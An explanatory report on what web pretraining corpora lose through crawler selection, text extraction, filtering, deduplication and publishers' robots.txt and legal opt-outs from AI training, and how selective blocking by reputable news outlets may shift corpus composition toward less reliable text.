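# What web pretraining corpora leave out, and how that affects what language models believe

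## How web pages become training text, and where they are lost

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the web. Programs called crawlers download pages, and corpus builders convert them to plain text, discard most of it and train a model on the rest. The missing text differs in kind from what remains. Some publishers refuse the crawlers or keep their articles behind a paywall, other pages disappear or change, and filters remove whole types of document. Researchers have measured many of these losses, but fewer have tested whether they change a model's answers about facts, politics or values.

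Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a hospital closure. The article can be lost at any of several steps before a model can learn from it. A crawler has to choose its address, check the site's robots.txt file for permission and download the page. Software then has to extract the text and recognise the language. The article also has to pass the corpus builder's filters and avoid removal as a duplicate.

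### Choosing the address

CCBot collects the pages for most open corpora. It is run by Common Crawl, a non-profit with about 18 staff that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. Common Crawl gives its archive away free, puts its size at more than 10 petabytes, and releases a new crawl about once a month. The July 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.2 million registered domains, including 603 million addresses that CCBot had never visited before, according to Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages, down from 2.61 billion a year earlier, according to Common Crawl's blog. This fall is weak evidence that more sites are refusing the crawler, because the monthly total also depends on the supply of addresses, the schedule of revisits and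 operating faults, as Common Crawl notes beside its statistics.

The list of candidate addresses, the CrawlDB, is much longer than any crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla report that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, says it held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. Common Crawl chooses among them by ranking domains by harmonic centrality. Roughly, every other domain adds one divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it to the domain being scored, so a direct link adds 1, a path of two links adds a half, and no path adds nothing. Addresses gain points if CCBot has not fetched them recently or ever, and Common Crawl then adjusts the cut-off until the list reaches its planned length. Domains with high scores also get more pages. This step loses the pages of sites that few others link to, and the hospital article may be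 among them even though the newspaper has not blocked any crawler. Common Crawl also runs a separate, more frequent crawl for news, but Baack found only one language model out of 47 that used it.

The result is only a sample of the web. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, Common Crawl does not "generally archive any entire website but a randomly selected subset of it". "Randomly" seems the wrong word if Baack's account of the scoring is right, because the selection favours well-linked domains by design. Nor can anyone give the sample as a percentage of the web. When Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list for one, in *CC as % of the web?*, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered 0%, "to quite a few decimal places", reasoning that servers can now generate an unlimited number of pages on request. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, added that the staff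 would like to crawl more deeply, but naive attempts easily end in "endless pools of unhelpful content".

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), by three Common Crawl engineers, estimates how steady the crawl's sample of domains is. The engineers treat the candidate domains as balls in an urn. In each round the crawler draws a fraction *c* of the urn, and a fraction *α* of the urn survives into the next round. If all domains behaved alike, the share of one crawl that turns up again *t* crawls later would be *c·α^t*, which shrinks towards zero. Across 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, no single pair of values for *c* and *α* fitted both this overlap and the growth in the number of distinct domains. The fit improved once the engineers added a permanent core, a fraction *κ* of the urn that every crawl contains, so that the overlap becomes *κ + (1 − κ)·c·α^t*. They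 estimate *κ* at about 0.4, which means that about 40% of the domains in the model are always present. The estimate is for domains, so it cannot be used to work out how many of a newspaper's articles CCBot has fetched.

A single crawl doesn't reliably show whether Common Crawl has ever captured a particular article. Its crawler, CCBot, returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026), and news articles seldom change after their first few days. An article can therefore be missing from this month's crawl but present in one from three years ago.

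### From the server to plain text

Before CCBot downloads any pages from a website, it reads robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages named crawlers may fetch. Two lines in this file are enough to exclude CCBot from the whole site. The crawl therefore loses the pages of publishers that refuse it, a growing group according to Baack. Some publishers also send lawyers' letters, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl told Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*. CCBot obeys robots.txt voluntarily, and the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

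If the site permits it, CCBot saves the server's first response but does not run the scripts that a browser would use to fetch more of the page. Thompson pointed out that these scripts load much of what a reader sees on most modern sites. The crawl misses that text, along with the parts of articles that paywalls hide from non-subscribers and anything said only in a video. Common Crawl also cuts off files at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so the ends of very long documents are missing.

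The saved page is HTML, full of menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too much menu text in it and ran a separate extraction program on the raw HTML. Any such program can mistake parts of an article for menus or advertisements and discard them. A language classifier then scores the extracted text, and FineWeb keeps only pages that score at least 0.65 for English. This removes pages in other languages and can also remove English pages that quote another language at length.

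### Filters and duplicates

The next step uses simple rules to approximate quality. FineWeb dropped adult sites using a blocklist of addresses, then dropped repetitive or malformed text. It later added three rules of its own, which discard a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, they removed about 22% of the tokens in a test crawl. These rules easily pass an article in ordinary paragraphs but may discard a table of hospital waiting times or a list of election results.

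Corpus builders also remove near-copies. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues did this after the first filters and before the three added rules. They split each document into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 short fingerprints from these, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their five-word runs, a single fingerprint matches with probability *s* and a whole group with probability *s^8*, so the chance of at least one matching group is *1 − (1 − s^8)^14*. This chance is about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 5% when *s* is 0.5. The software keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates.

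News is especially vulnerable to this because outlets republish each other's stories. If fifty sites have copied the hospital article and all the versions fall into one cluster, only one is kept, and the odds are fifty to one that it comes from a site other than the newspaper's. The corpus then keeps the facts without their original source. If only the newspaper has corrected its version, the odds are also fifty to one that the surviving text contains the error.

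Removing duplicates cut FineWeb from roughly 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and later filters cut it to 15 trillion. The builders first tried to remove duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots at once. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in one they examined, the surviving tenth was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that CCBot fetches repeatedly can appear in the corpus many times. This gives extra weight to the permanent core of well-linked sites.

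### The corpora that researchers can open

Four corpora, all made from Common Crawl, recur in research on missing text:

- C4, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer (2019)* introduced, is about 750 GB of English from the April 2019 crawl. Its builders dropped every page with a word from a list of obscenities and, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora (2021)* records, required an English score of 0.99.
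- FineWeb is the 15-trillion-token English corpus described above.
- FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier, trained on a language model's ratings, scored as educational.
- DCLM, from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, starts from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl before 2023. After cleaning and removing duplicates, its builders kept the tenth of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest, 3.8 trillion tokens.

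Much less is public about the data behind commercial models. More than 80% of the tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, and Baack could confirm that 30 of 47 text models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of it. OpenAI gave no information for GPT-4, and neither did Meta for Llama 2. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A change in the questions may explain part of that fall, but training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. A model with downloadable weights is not necessarily better documented. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release such models, averaged 30.

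Recent documents from Anthropic illustrate the usual level of detail. The system card for Claude Fable 5 describes "a proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In a training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says that it crawled the web between March 2024 and July 2026 and that its crawler respects paywalls and, "where appropriate", robots.txt. It describes its sources only as "most forms of publicly available online data". An outsider cannot tell from this whether the training data include the hospital article.

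Researchers work with the open corpora because anyone can search them for a site, count its tokens, remove it and train a model again. It is unclear how far the results apply to closed models. A company may have licensed an archive that Common Crawl lacks. If it runs its own crawler, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, some sites may block that crawler but allow Common Crawl's CCBot.

### What counts as a model's belief

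"Model belief" here means a claim that a model produces or selects consistently across differently worded questions. The term does not imply inner conviction. A single answer is weak evidence of a belief because a model may accept a statement in one wording and reject it in another.

Multiple choice is the easiest measure to run, and it works even on a base model, one that has finished pretraining but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. MMLU, a widely used test of school and professional knowledge, offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. Li and colleagues correct for guessing on many of their tasks by rescaling scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. When Penedo and colleagues trained a small model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb, its MMLU score rose from 33% to 37%, or from about 0.11 to 0.16 on the corrected scale. Multiple choice has a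 weakness as a way to study beliefs, because the model must pick one of the answers the examiner thought of.

Open questions avoid this. The model answers in its own words, and a person or a second model grades the answer against a reference or on a scale, such as how far it endorses a government's account of an event. These answers are closer to what users see, but the grader's mistakes and biases affect the result.

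A third method is to ask one model the same question in several languages, or to ask several models, and compare the answers. This is useful for contested and moral questions because it doesn't require an agreed correct answer. But a difference between two answers doesn't identify its cause, because models differ in much besides their corpora, and a single model has seen more text in some languages than in others.

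### Refusal, absence and changed belief

Three claims each need their own evidence: that newspapers block AI crawlers, that models never read newspapers, and that models are misinformed. Writers on this subject often infer each claim from the one before it.

A site's refusal to be crawled is the easiest reason for a loss to establish. Common Crawl has saved the robots.txt files it encounters since 2016, so anyone can check when a site began blocking its crawler, CCBot. But a site that blocks CCBot may still be in a corpus, because blocking doesn't remove pages from earlier crawls, and a corpus such as FineWeb uses snapshots going back to 2013. *The New York Times* blocks CCBot, yet Common Crawl held a substantial amount of its content when ChatGPT appeared, according to evidence in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI that Baack cites. Text from a blocked site can also enter a corpus through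 copies on other sites. Many other pages are missing even though their owners never blocked any crawler. To show that a page is missing, a researcher has to search the finished corpus for both its text and the site's address.

Changed belief is the hardest of the three to show. A model may learn the missing facts from another source, or it might not have learned them even if the missing text had been included. The cleanest test is to train models that are identical except for the text in question. Penedo and colleagues chose their filters this way. For each version of the data, they trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on a different random portion and from a different random start, and averaged the scores so that chance differences were less likely to be mistaken for effects of the data. Continued pretraining, a variant that takes less compute, gives an existing model additional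 text and measures what changes. Outsiders can run neither test with the full corpus of a closed commercial model. They see only its answers, which also depend on post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, and sometimes on retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a question is asked.

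## Sites that refuse AI crawlers, and who decides it

Most ways of refusing AI training are requests, which keep text out of a corpus only if someone reads them and complies. The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) distinguishes these declarative mechanisms, such as robots.txt, page metadata and terms of service, from active ones, such as paywalls and the selective blocking of crawlers. On many sites, the hosting company refuses by default, without the owner having chosen to.

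### How a site refuses

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group begins with the names of the crawlers it covers and then lists the paths they may or may not fetch. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data might write:

```
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The first group shuts out CCBot and GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, from the whole site, because every path starts with a slash. The second group lets all other crawlers fetch everything, but its Content-Signal line permits use of the content in search and refuses it in training. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, introduced these signals in 2025, according to *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026).

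A `Disallow` line covers fetching, while a `Content-Signal` line covers how the text is used afterwards. If a site has only the signal, CCBot may still fetch its pages, and anyone who builds a corpus from Common Crawl would have to look up the refusal separately.

With the TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol, a site can state its refusal in a dedicated file, in the header that a server sends with each page, or in a tag on the page. Hardly any sites use it. Xue (2024), in *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols*, found the file in only 263 of 9.2 million records that Common Crawl scanned.

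Terms of service are more flexible, since a lawyer can write them to permit search and academic research but forbid commercial training. Most crawlers ignore these terms.

A site can also have its server, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, recognise crawlers by name or IP address and refuse their requests. This can stop crawlers that ignore robots.txt, provided the filter recognises them. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so audits that check only that file miss them.

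### What European law requires

Robots.txt has no legal force of its own, but EU copyright law can give it some. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial AI developer, copy it for text and data mining. This exception doesn't apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" this use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them.

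The law does not specify a mechanism, as Mark Nottingham pointed out in 2024. The European Commission consulted on accepted protocols from December 2025 to January 2026, but had not published a list by October 2026. National laws also differ. Germany recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovak law does not require any particular form.

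Lawenda's review of the cases shows that courts have not settled what counts as a machine-readable objection. The District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In Hamburg, a regional court remarked that a disclaimer in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, and on appeal the higher court called the question disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

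The directive lets the rightholder choose whether to reserve rights, but a freelance reporter may own an article on a newspaper's site while a hosting company writes the site's robots.txt file. It is legally unclear whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

### The largest sources refuse most often

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, made the first large audit of these refusals over time. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora made from Common Crawl. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 in all after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 domains chosen at random from the 10.1 million that all three corpora shared. For these roughly 14,000 domains, they collected monthly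 copies of robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

| Restriction | Top 100 domains | Top 2,000 domains | Random sample | Share of C4's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In robots.txt | 38.4% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| In terms of service | 64.1% | 51.2% | 15.7% | 43.2% |

The robots.txt restrictions were recent. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from restricted domains, and by April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, with news sites prominent among them. The rise began directly after OpenAI and Google published the names GPTBot and Google-Extended for site owners to use in robots.txt.

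For these figures, Longpre and colleagues counted a token as restricted if its domain fully excluded at least one crawler from a group that included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, so the loss to any one of them is smaller. Among C4's largest domains, those that excluded OpenAI held 25.9% of tokens, those that excluded Common Crawl 13.3%, and those that excluded Meta 4.1%. A new corpus made from Common Crawl would lose about half as much of this text as one that OpenAI crawled for itself. The audit estimates what a crawler that honored the refusals would lose if it returned to the same sites. C4 itself dates from 2019, so a refusal in 2024 removes nothing from it.

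Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did, though many of them restricted crawling in general, and clauses about generative AI became common only in 2024. The estimate for C4 is rough, give or take about 15 percentage points. The Hamburg dispute over ordinary language could still matter a lot, because if terms of service counted as valid reservations, the restricted part of a corpus like C4 might be several times larger than the part restricted by robots.txt.

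Sites' terms of service often conflicted with their robots.txt files. Many sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file. Others permitted non-commercial use in their terms, but their robots.txt files blocked crawlers that academics rely on. Some owners seem to have got the crawler names wrong, since 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic does not recognise, but did not block ClaudeBot, its documented crawler.

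### Who writes the refusal

Xue's counts contain an early sign that site owners may not have been acting individually. Google-Extended appeared in none of 20 million robots.txt files from early October 2023, but in 317,232 of 30 million from December. Xue suggested that people had added it after seeing Google's announcement, but the jump would have looked the same if a few hosting companies had changed their templates.

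Lawenda tried to distinguish opt-outs chosen by site owners from those set by platforms. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded from July to September for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The Polish list also drew on earlier crawls and on links. 3,445,751 sites responded. Lawenda counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt excluded a named generative-AI crawler from the whole site, or if it carried another recognised signal, such as `ai-train=no`. A robots.txt that blocked every crawler without mentioning AI did not count.

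Lawenda then compared the files with the templates of known platforms and hosting companies. A file counted as a vendor default if it matched a template that refuses AI training unless the owner changes it, and as a vendor option if it matched one that the owner has to switch on. Lawenda classed files that were identical byte for byte on two or more sites as shared, and the rest as individual.

Few sites refused AI crawlers, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults produced 78% of refusals in the Czech Republic and 71% in Slovakia, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. This is largely because of one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops in both markets. Without its template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

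Sites were far more likely to block AI crawlers when their platform did so by default than when owners had to turn the block on. IdoSell blocks AI crawlers by default, and 95.2% of its Polish shops carried the block. For Shoptet, the share was between 60% and 67% in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. Where owners had to act, at most 2.1% of sites behind Cloudflare used its ready-made robots.txt, and 0.19% of Squarespace sites used that platform's setting.

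The refusals on Shoptet shops probably come from a platform default rather than from shopkeepers disliking AI training more than other site owners do. Archived files show that Shoptet's refusal line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which fits a single software release. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, the refusal was already selected.

Platforms also seem to explain differences between countries better than national law does. In a model that leaves out the customers of one German hosting company, Lawenda estimated that the Czech refusal rate was 3.24 percentage points higher than the German one. Accounting for each site's platform reduced the gap to 0.33 points. This is a statistical association, and it probably overstates the platforms' role because Lawenda identified the platforms from the same robots.txt files that contained the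 refusals.

These defaults may have little effect on what models learn. They cover online shops, and Shoptet's line opts out of training but doesn't stop CCBot from fetching the pages. Popular sites probably matter more. Those on the Tranco list, a ranking of the web's most visited domains, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

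Even counting only the individual files overstates how many owners wrote a refusal themselves. A check found that software had apparently generated 43% of them. After Lawenda removed trivial differences such as blank lines and the site's own name, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had a refusal in a file unique to that site. People who post on social media usually have no file to edit. According to Tech Policy Press, Bluesky proposed letting its users state their own preferences about AI and faced a backlash from some who thought it was opening their posts to training.

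Cloudflare can change the refusal settings of far more sites than a shop platform can, and it has been moving from offering refusal as an option towards making it the default. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains in its network whether to block AI crawlers. A year later, *Your site, your rules* (Cloudflare, 2026) announced separate controls for search, agent and training bots for all customers. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by August 2026 sites funded by advertising refused training by default. Longpre and colleagues found advertisements on 53.2% of the largest domains but only 5.4% of the random ones, so a default tied to advertising mostly affects the kind of site that supplies the most text.

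An owner might hesitate to refuse AI training mainly because doing so could also block search crawlers. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that Cloudflare's planned defaults for 15 September could block Googlebot, which Google uses for search and other purposes, on sites that refused training. On that date, Cloudflare introduced a setting that refuses training but lets these mixed-use crawlers keep accessing sites for search. Google and Apple already honoured training refusals, but Bing's support through robots.txt was still pending (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*).

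### Why a crawl undercounts the sites that refuse it

Lawenda's five national lists come from Common Crawl, whose crawler, CCBot, rarely records a site that blocks it. The lists therefore leave out many of the sites that a count of refusals should include.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes all 493,505 registered .sk domains, which allowed Lawenda to measure the error in the opt-out rate from the Common Crawl list. In a random sample of 10,000 domains, 7,787 sites responded, and 4.30% of those opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The rate on the Common Crawl list was 2.94%, about a third lower.

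| Slovak sites that responded | On the Common Crawl list (2,010) | Not on the list (5,777) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out and block CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Opt out without naming CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |
| All opt-outs | 2.94% | 4.78% |

The whole excess outside the list comes from sites that block CCBot. Lawenda calls this result "close to definitional", since a crawler cannot record a site it is not allowed to fetch, but measuring the excess required the registry sample. The other four registries do not publish their lists, so the error there is unknown.

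Common Crawl's list also contains too many platform shops, which partly hides the first error. Vendor defaults made up 71% of refusals on the Slovak list but 30% in the registry sample. Other refusals therefore amounted to about 0.85% of sites on the list and 3.0% in the sample, so the list understated them by a factor of three or more.

The same caution applies to Longpre and colleagues, for a different reason. They chose domains that were already in the corpora and followed their robots.txt files over time, so a site could start blocking CCBot without dropping out of the sample. Sites that had refused before the corpora were made were less likely to be in it. The bias was probably small, because full restrictions on AI crawlers were rare before 2023, but an audit that takes its sites from a 2026 crawl would miss many more such sites.

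### Which crawlers obey

Common Crawl says that its crawler, CCBot, follows robots.txt, and the Slovak sample is good evidence that it usually does, at least on Slovak sites. Lawenda's figures imply that 166 of the sampled sites named CCBot in their refusal. About 26% of all responding sites were on Common Crawl's list, so if CCBot ignored robots.txt, around 43 of the 166 would be expected on it. Only seven were, and some of those may have added the refusal after CCBot's last visit.

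The evidence on commercial crawlers is less clear. ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI traffic, counted roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A crawler can obey robots.txt without rereading it before every page, so a low share doesn't mean the crawlers ignored it. That share is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property, which is often enough for the crawlers to follow the rules. We can't tell from the count whether they did.

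In a 2025 study that Lawenda cites, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues tested compliance directly and found that it was selective. Publishers and AI companies may disagree partly because crawlers do different jobs. When publishers accused several developers of bypassing robots.txt in 2024, Longpre and colleagues thought the companies might be treating retrieval for a user's question differently from collection for training. OpenAI, for instance, used GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User for live browsing. If a newspaper blocks only GPTBot, a visit from ChatGPT-User does not break its rule, though the publisher may feel that the visit violates the rule's spirit.

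Site owners can use server logs to detect a crawler fetching a forbidden page, but not to find out whether a company trained on a copy it bought or found elsewhere.

### One instruction for several companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a single robots.txt instruction against AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who wrote the specification, said the same day that his company had started to implement it (Rijo 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). The instruction is an ordinary robots.txt group with `__usage_ai-training` in place of a crawler's name. Adding `Disallow: /` beneath it opts the whole site out of training, and `Allow` can exempt a directory from the opt-out. Site owners no longer have to find and correctly spell the name of every participating company's crawler.

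According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, no existing rule counts as the new signal, not even a group addressed to all crawlers. Owners who have already refused therefore need to add another group if they want the shared signal, although OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply. Microsoft plans to begin honouring the signal on 1 February 2027, and Google early that year. OpenAI has promised support "in the coming months", Anthropic has given no date, and Meta has not committed to the signal.

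The proposal is not yet a standard. Kelley submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). An IETF working group already has a rival draft that would put a `Content-Usage` line in robots.txt or in the server's response. Cooper thinks adoption by the four companies could make Kelley's version the de facto standard anyway. Kelley's version may also have some influence in Europe, where signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting machine-readable preferences.

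Cooper's main complaint is that the signal has no matching instruction for search, so an owner cannot use it to permit search and refuse training in the same simple form. Under Google's version, a site that refuses training will also disappear from Gemini answers that cite web pages, though its position in ordinary search results will not change.

Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition on publishing standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, a media company, called the signal "window dressing" and told reporters that the companies had not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. A newspaper that adds only the new group has not disallowed CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so its articles can still enter the archive and any corpus made from it, including open ones.

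If site owners behave as they did in Lawenda's data, few are likely to add the group themselves. How widely it is used will then depend mostly on whether companies such as Shoptet and Cloudflare add it to their customers' files by default.

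## News outlets that block AI crawlers, and those that stay open

News sites block AI crawlers far more often than online shops do, and most of the news sites that block them have good ratings for accuracy. If crawlers obey the blocks, a new corpus should contain a larger share of unreliable and partisan text than an old one. Any effect on a model's answers is harder to determine, because experiments on partisan text have changed the training data much more than blocking is likely to.

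### Which outlets refuse

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites and from 3,668 news outlets. The organisation Media Bias/Fact Check had rated each outlet for factual accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets, 34.2% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million sites.

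| Media Bias/Fact Check rating | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not combine the accuracy and leaning ratings, so we can't tell whether an accurate but partisan outlet behaves more like other accurate outlets or other partisan ones.

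The large gap between left and right appears only with the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used scores from an earlier study that matched Twitter accounts to US voter records. The scores run from −1, for sites whose links were shared only by registered Democrats, to +1, for sites whose links were shared only by registered Republicans. They classed sites at or beyond 0.5 in either direction as hyperpartisan. Among about 15,200 scored sites, 7.3% of the hyperpartisan left and 7.0% of the hyperpartisan right blocked GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of the balanced sites. Partisan sites block less often on both measures. In September 2022, before OpenAI announced GPTBot, balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's CCBot at about the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%).

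*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites fully excluded at least one of 63 AI crawlers. Misinformation sites more often lack the file, and across all working sites the figures are about 58% and 7%.

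Archived copies of the files show when the gap appeared. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected six snapshots from the Internet Archive, three of which are below.

| Snapshot | GPTBot, reputable | GPTBot, misinformation | CCBot, reputable | CCBot, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 45.1% | 2.2% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

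Most of the reputable sites that refused AI crawlers did so within a few months of OpenAI's announcement. Some publishers also follow news about particular crawlers. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites went from giving it partial access to refusing it entirely.

Popularity may explain part of the gap between misinformation sites and reputable ones. Among the 10,000 most visited domains, four of the 14 working misinformation sites fully excluded an AI crawler. That rate is higher than for misinformation sites in general but well below the rate for reputable sites. Blocking also varies by country and type of publisher. Fletcher (2024) found in *How many news websites block AI crawlers* that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, ranging from 79% in the United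 States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines with a print history blocked more often than broadcasters or outlets that began online.

Many publishers block AI crawlers because they want to be paid. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but refused other companies' crawlers. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes the *Journal*, began disallowing all bots by default, as about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites now do. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the *Journal* exempts more than 60 bots, three of them OpenAI's. OpenAI can therefore still collect text from newspapers that a new open corpus would have to leave out. An outlet that mainly wants to persuade people, as some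 state-controlled media do, may have less reason to block crawlers until it is paid.

### How selective refusal changes the mix

Let *u* be the share of a news corpus that comes from unreliable outlets. If refusals remove a fraction *m* of the unreliable text and a fraction *r* of the reliable text, the new unreliable share is

*u(1 − m) / [u(1 − m) + (1 − u)(1 − r)]*

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 articles, 800 come from reliable outlets and 200 from unreliable ones. At the GPTBot blocking rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for outlets with high and low factual reporting, 44.6% of the reliable articles (about 357) and 96.3% of the unreliable ones (about 193) would remain. The unreliable share would rise from 20% to 35%.

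The number of unreliable articles has fallen by seven, but their share has risen because the corpus has lost nearly half its articles, and most of the lost ones were reliable. If the builder collects more articles in the same proportions to get back to 1,000, the corpus will contain about 350 unreliable articles. News is only a small part of a general web corpus, so the unreliable share of the whole corpus changes much less.

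This calculation assumes that all outlets supply the same amount of text, nobody republishes the lost articles and crawlers obey every refusal. Outlets actually supply different amounts, and Longpre and colleagues found that the domains with the most text refuse most often. If this also holds among reliable newspapers, the unreliable share would be above 35%. Republication can lower that share, because copies of an article on other sites can remain available after its publisher refuses crawlers, though those sites may be poorly rated.

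Crawlers don't always obey requests to stay out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies that found the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respecting robots.txt. But Nakashima (2026) reported in *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* that a Californian local news outlet complained that AI bots had ignored its request. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines* found that chatbots had also retrieved information from publishers that had blocked their crawlers, though this finding concerns retrieval, not training. If crawlers ignored half of all refusals, the unreliable share in the example would rise to only 25%.

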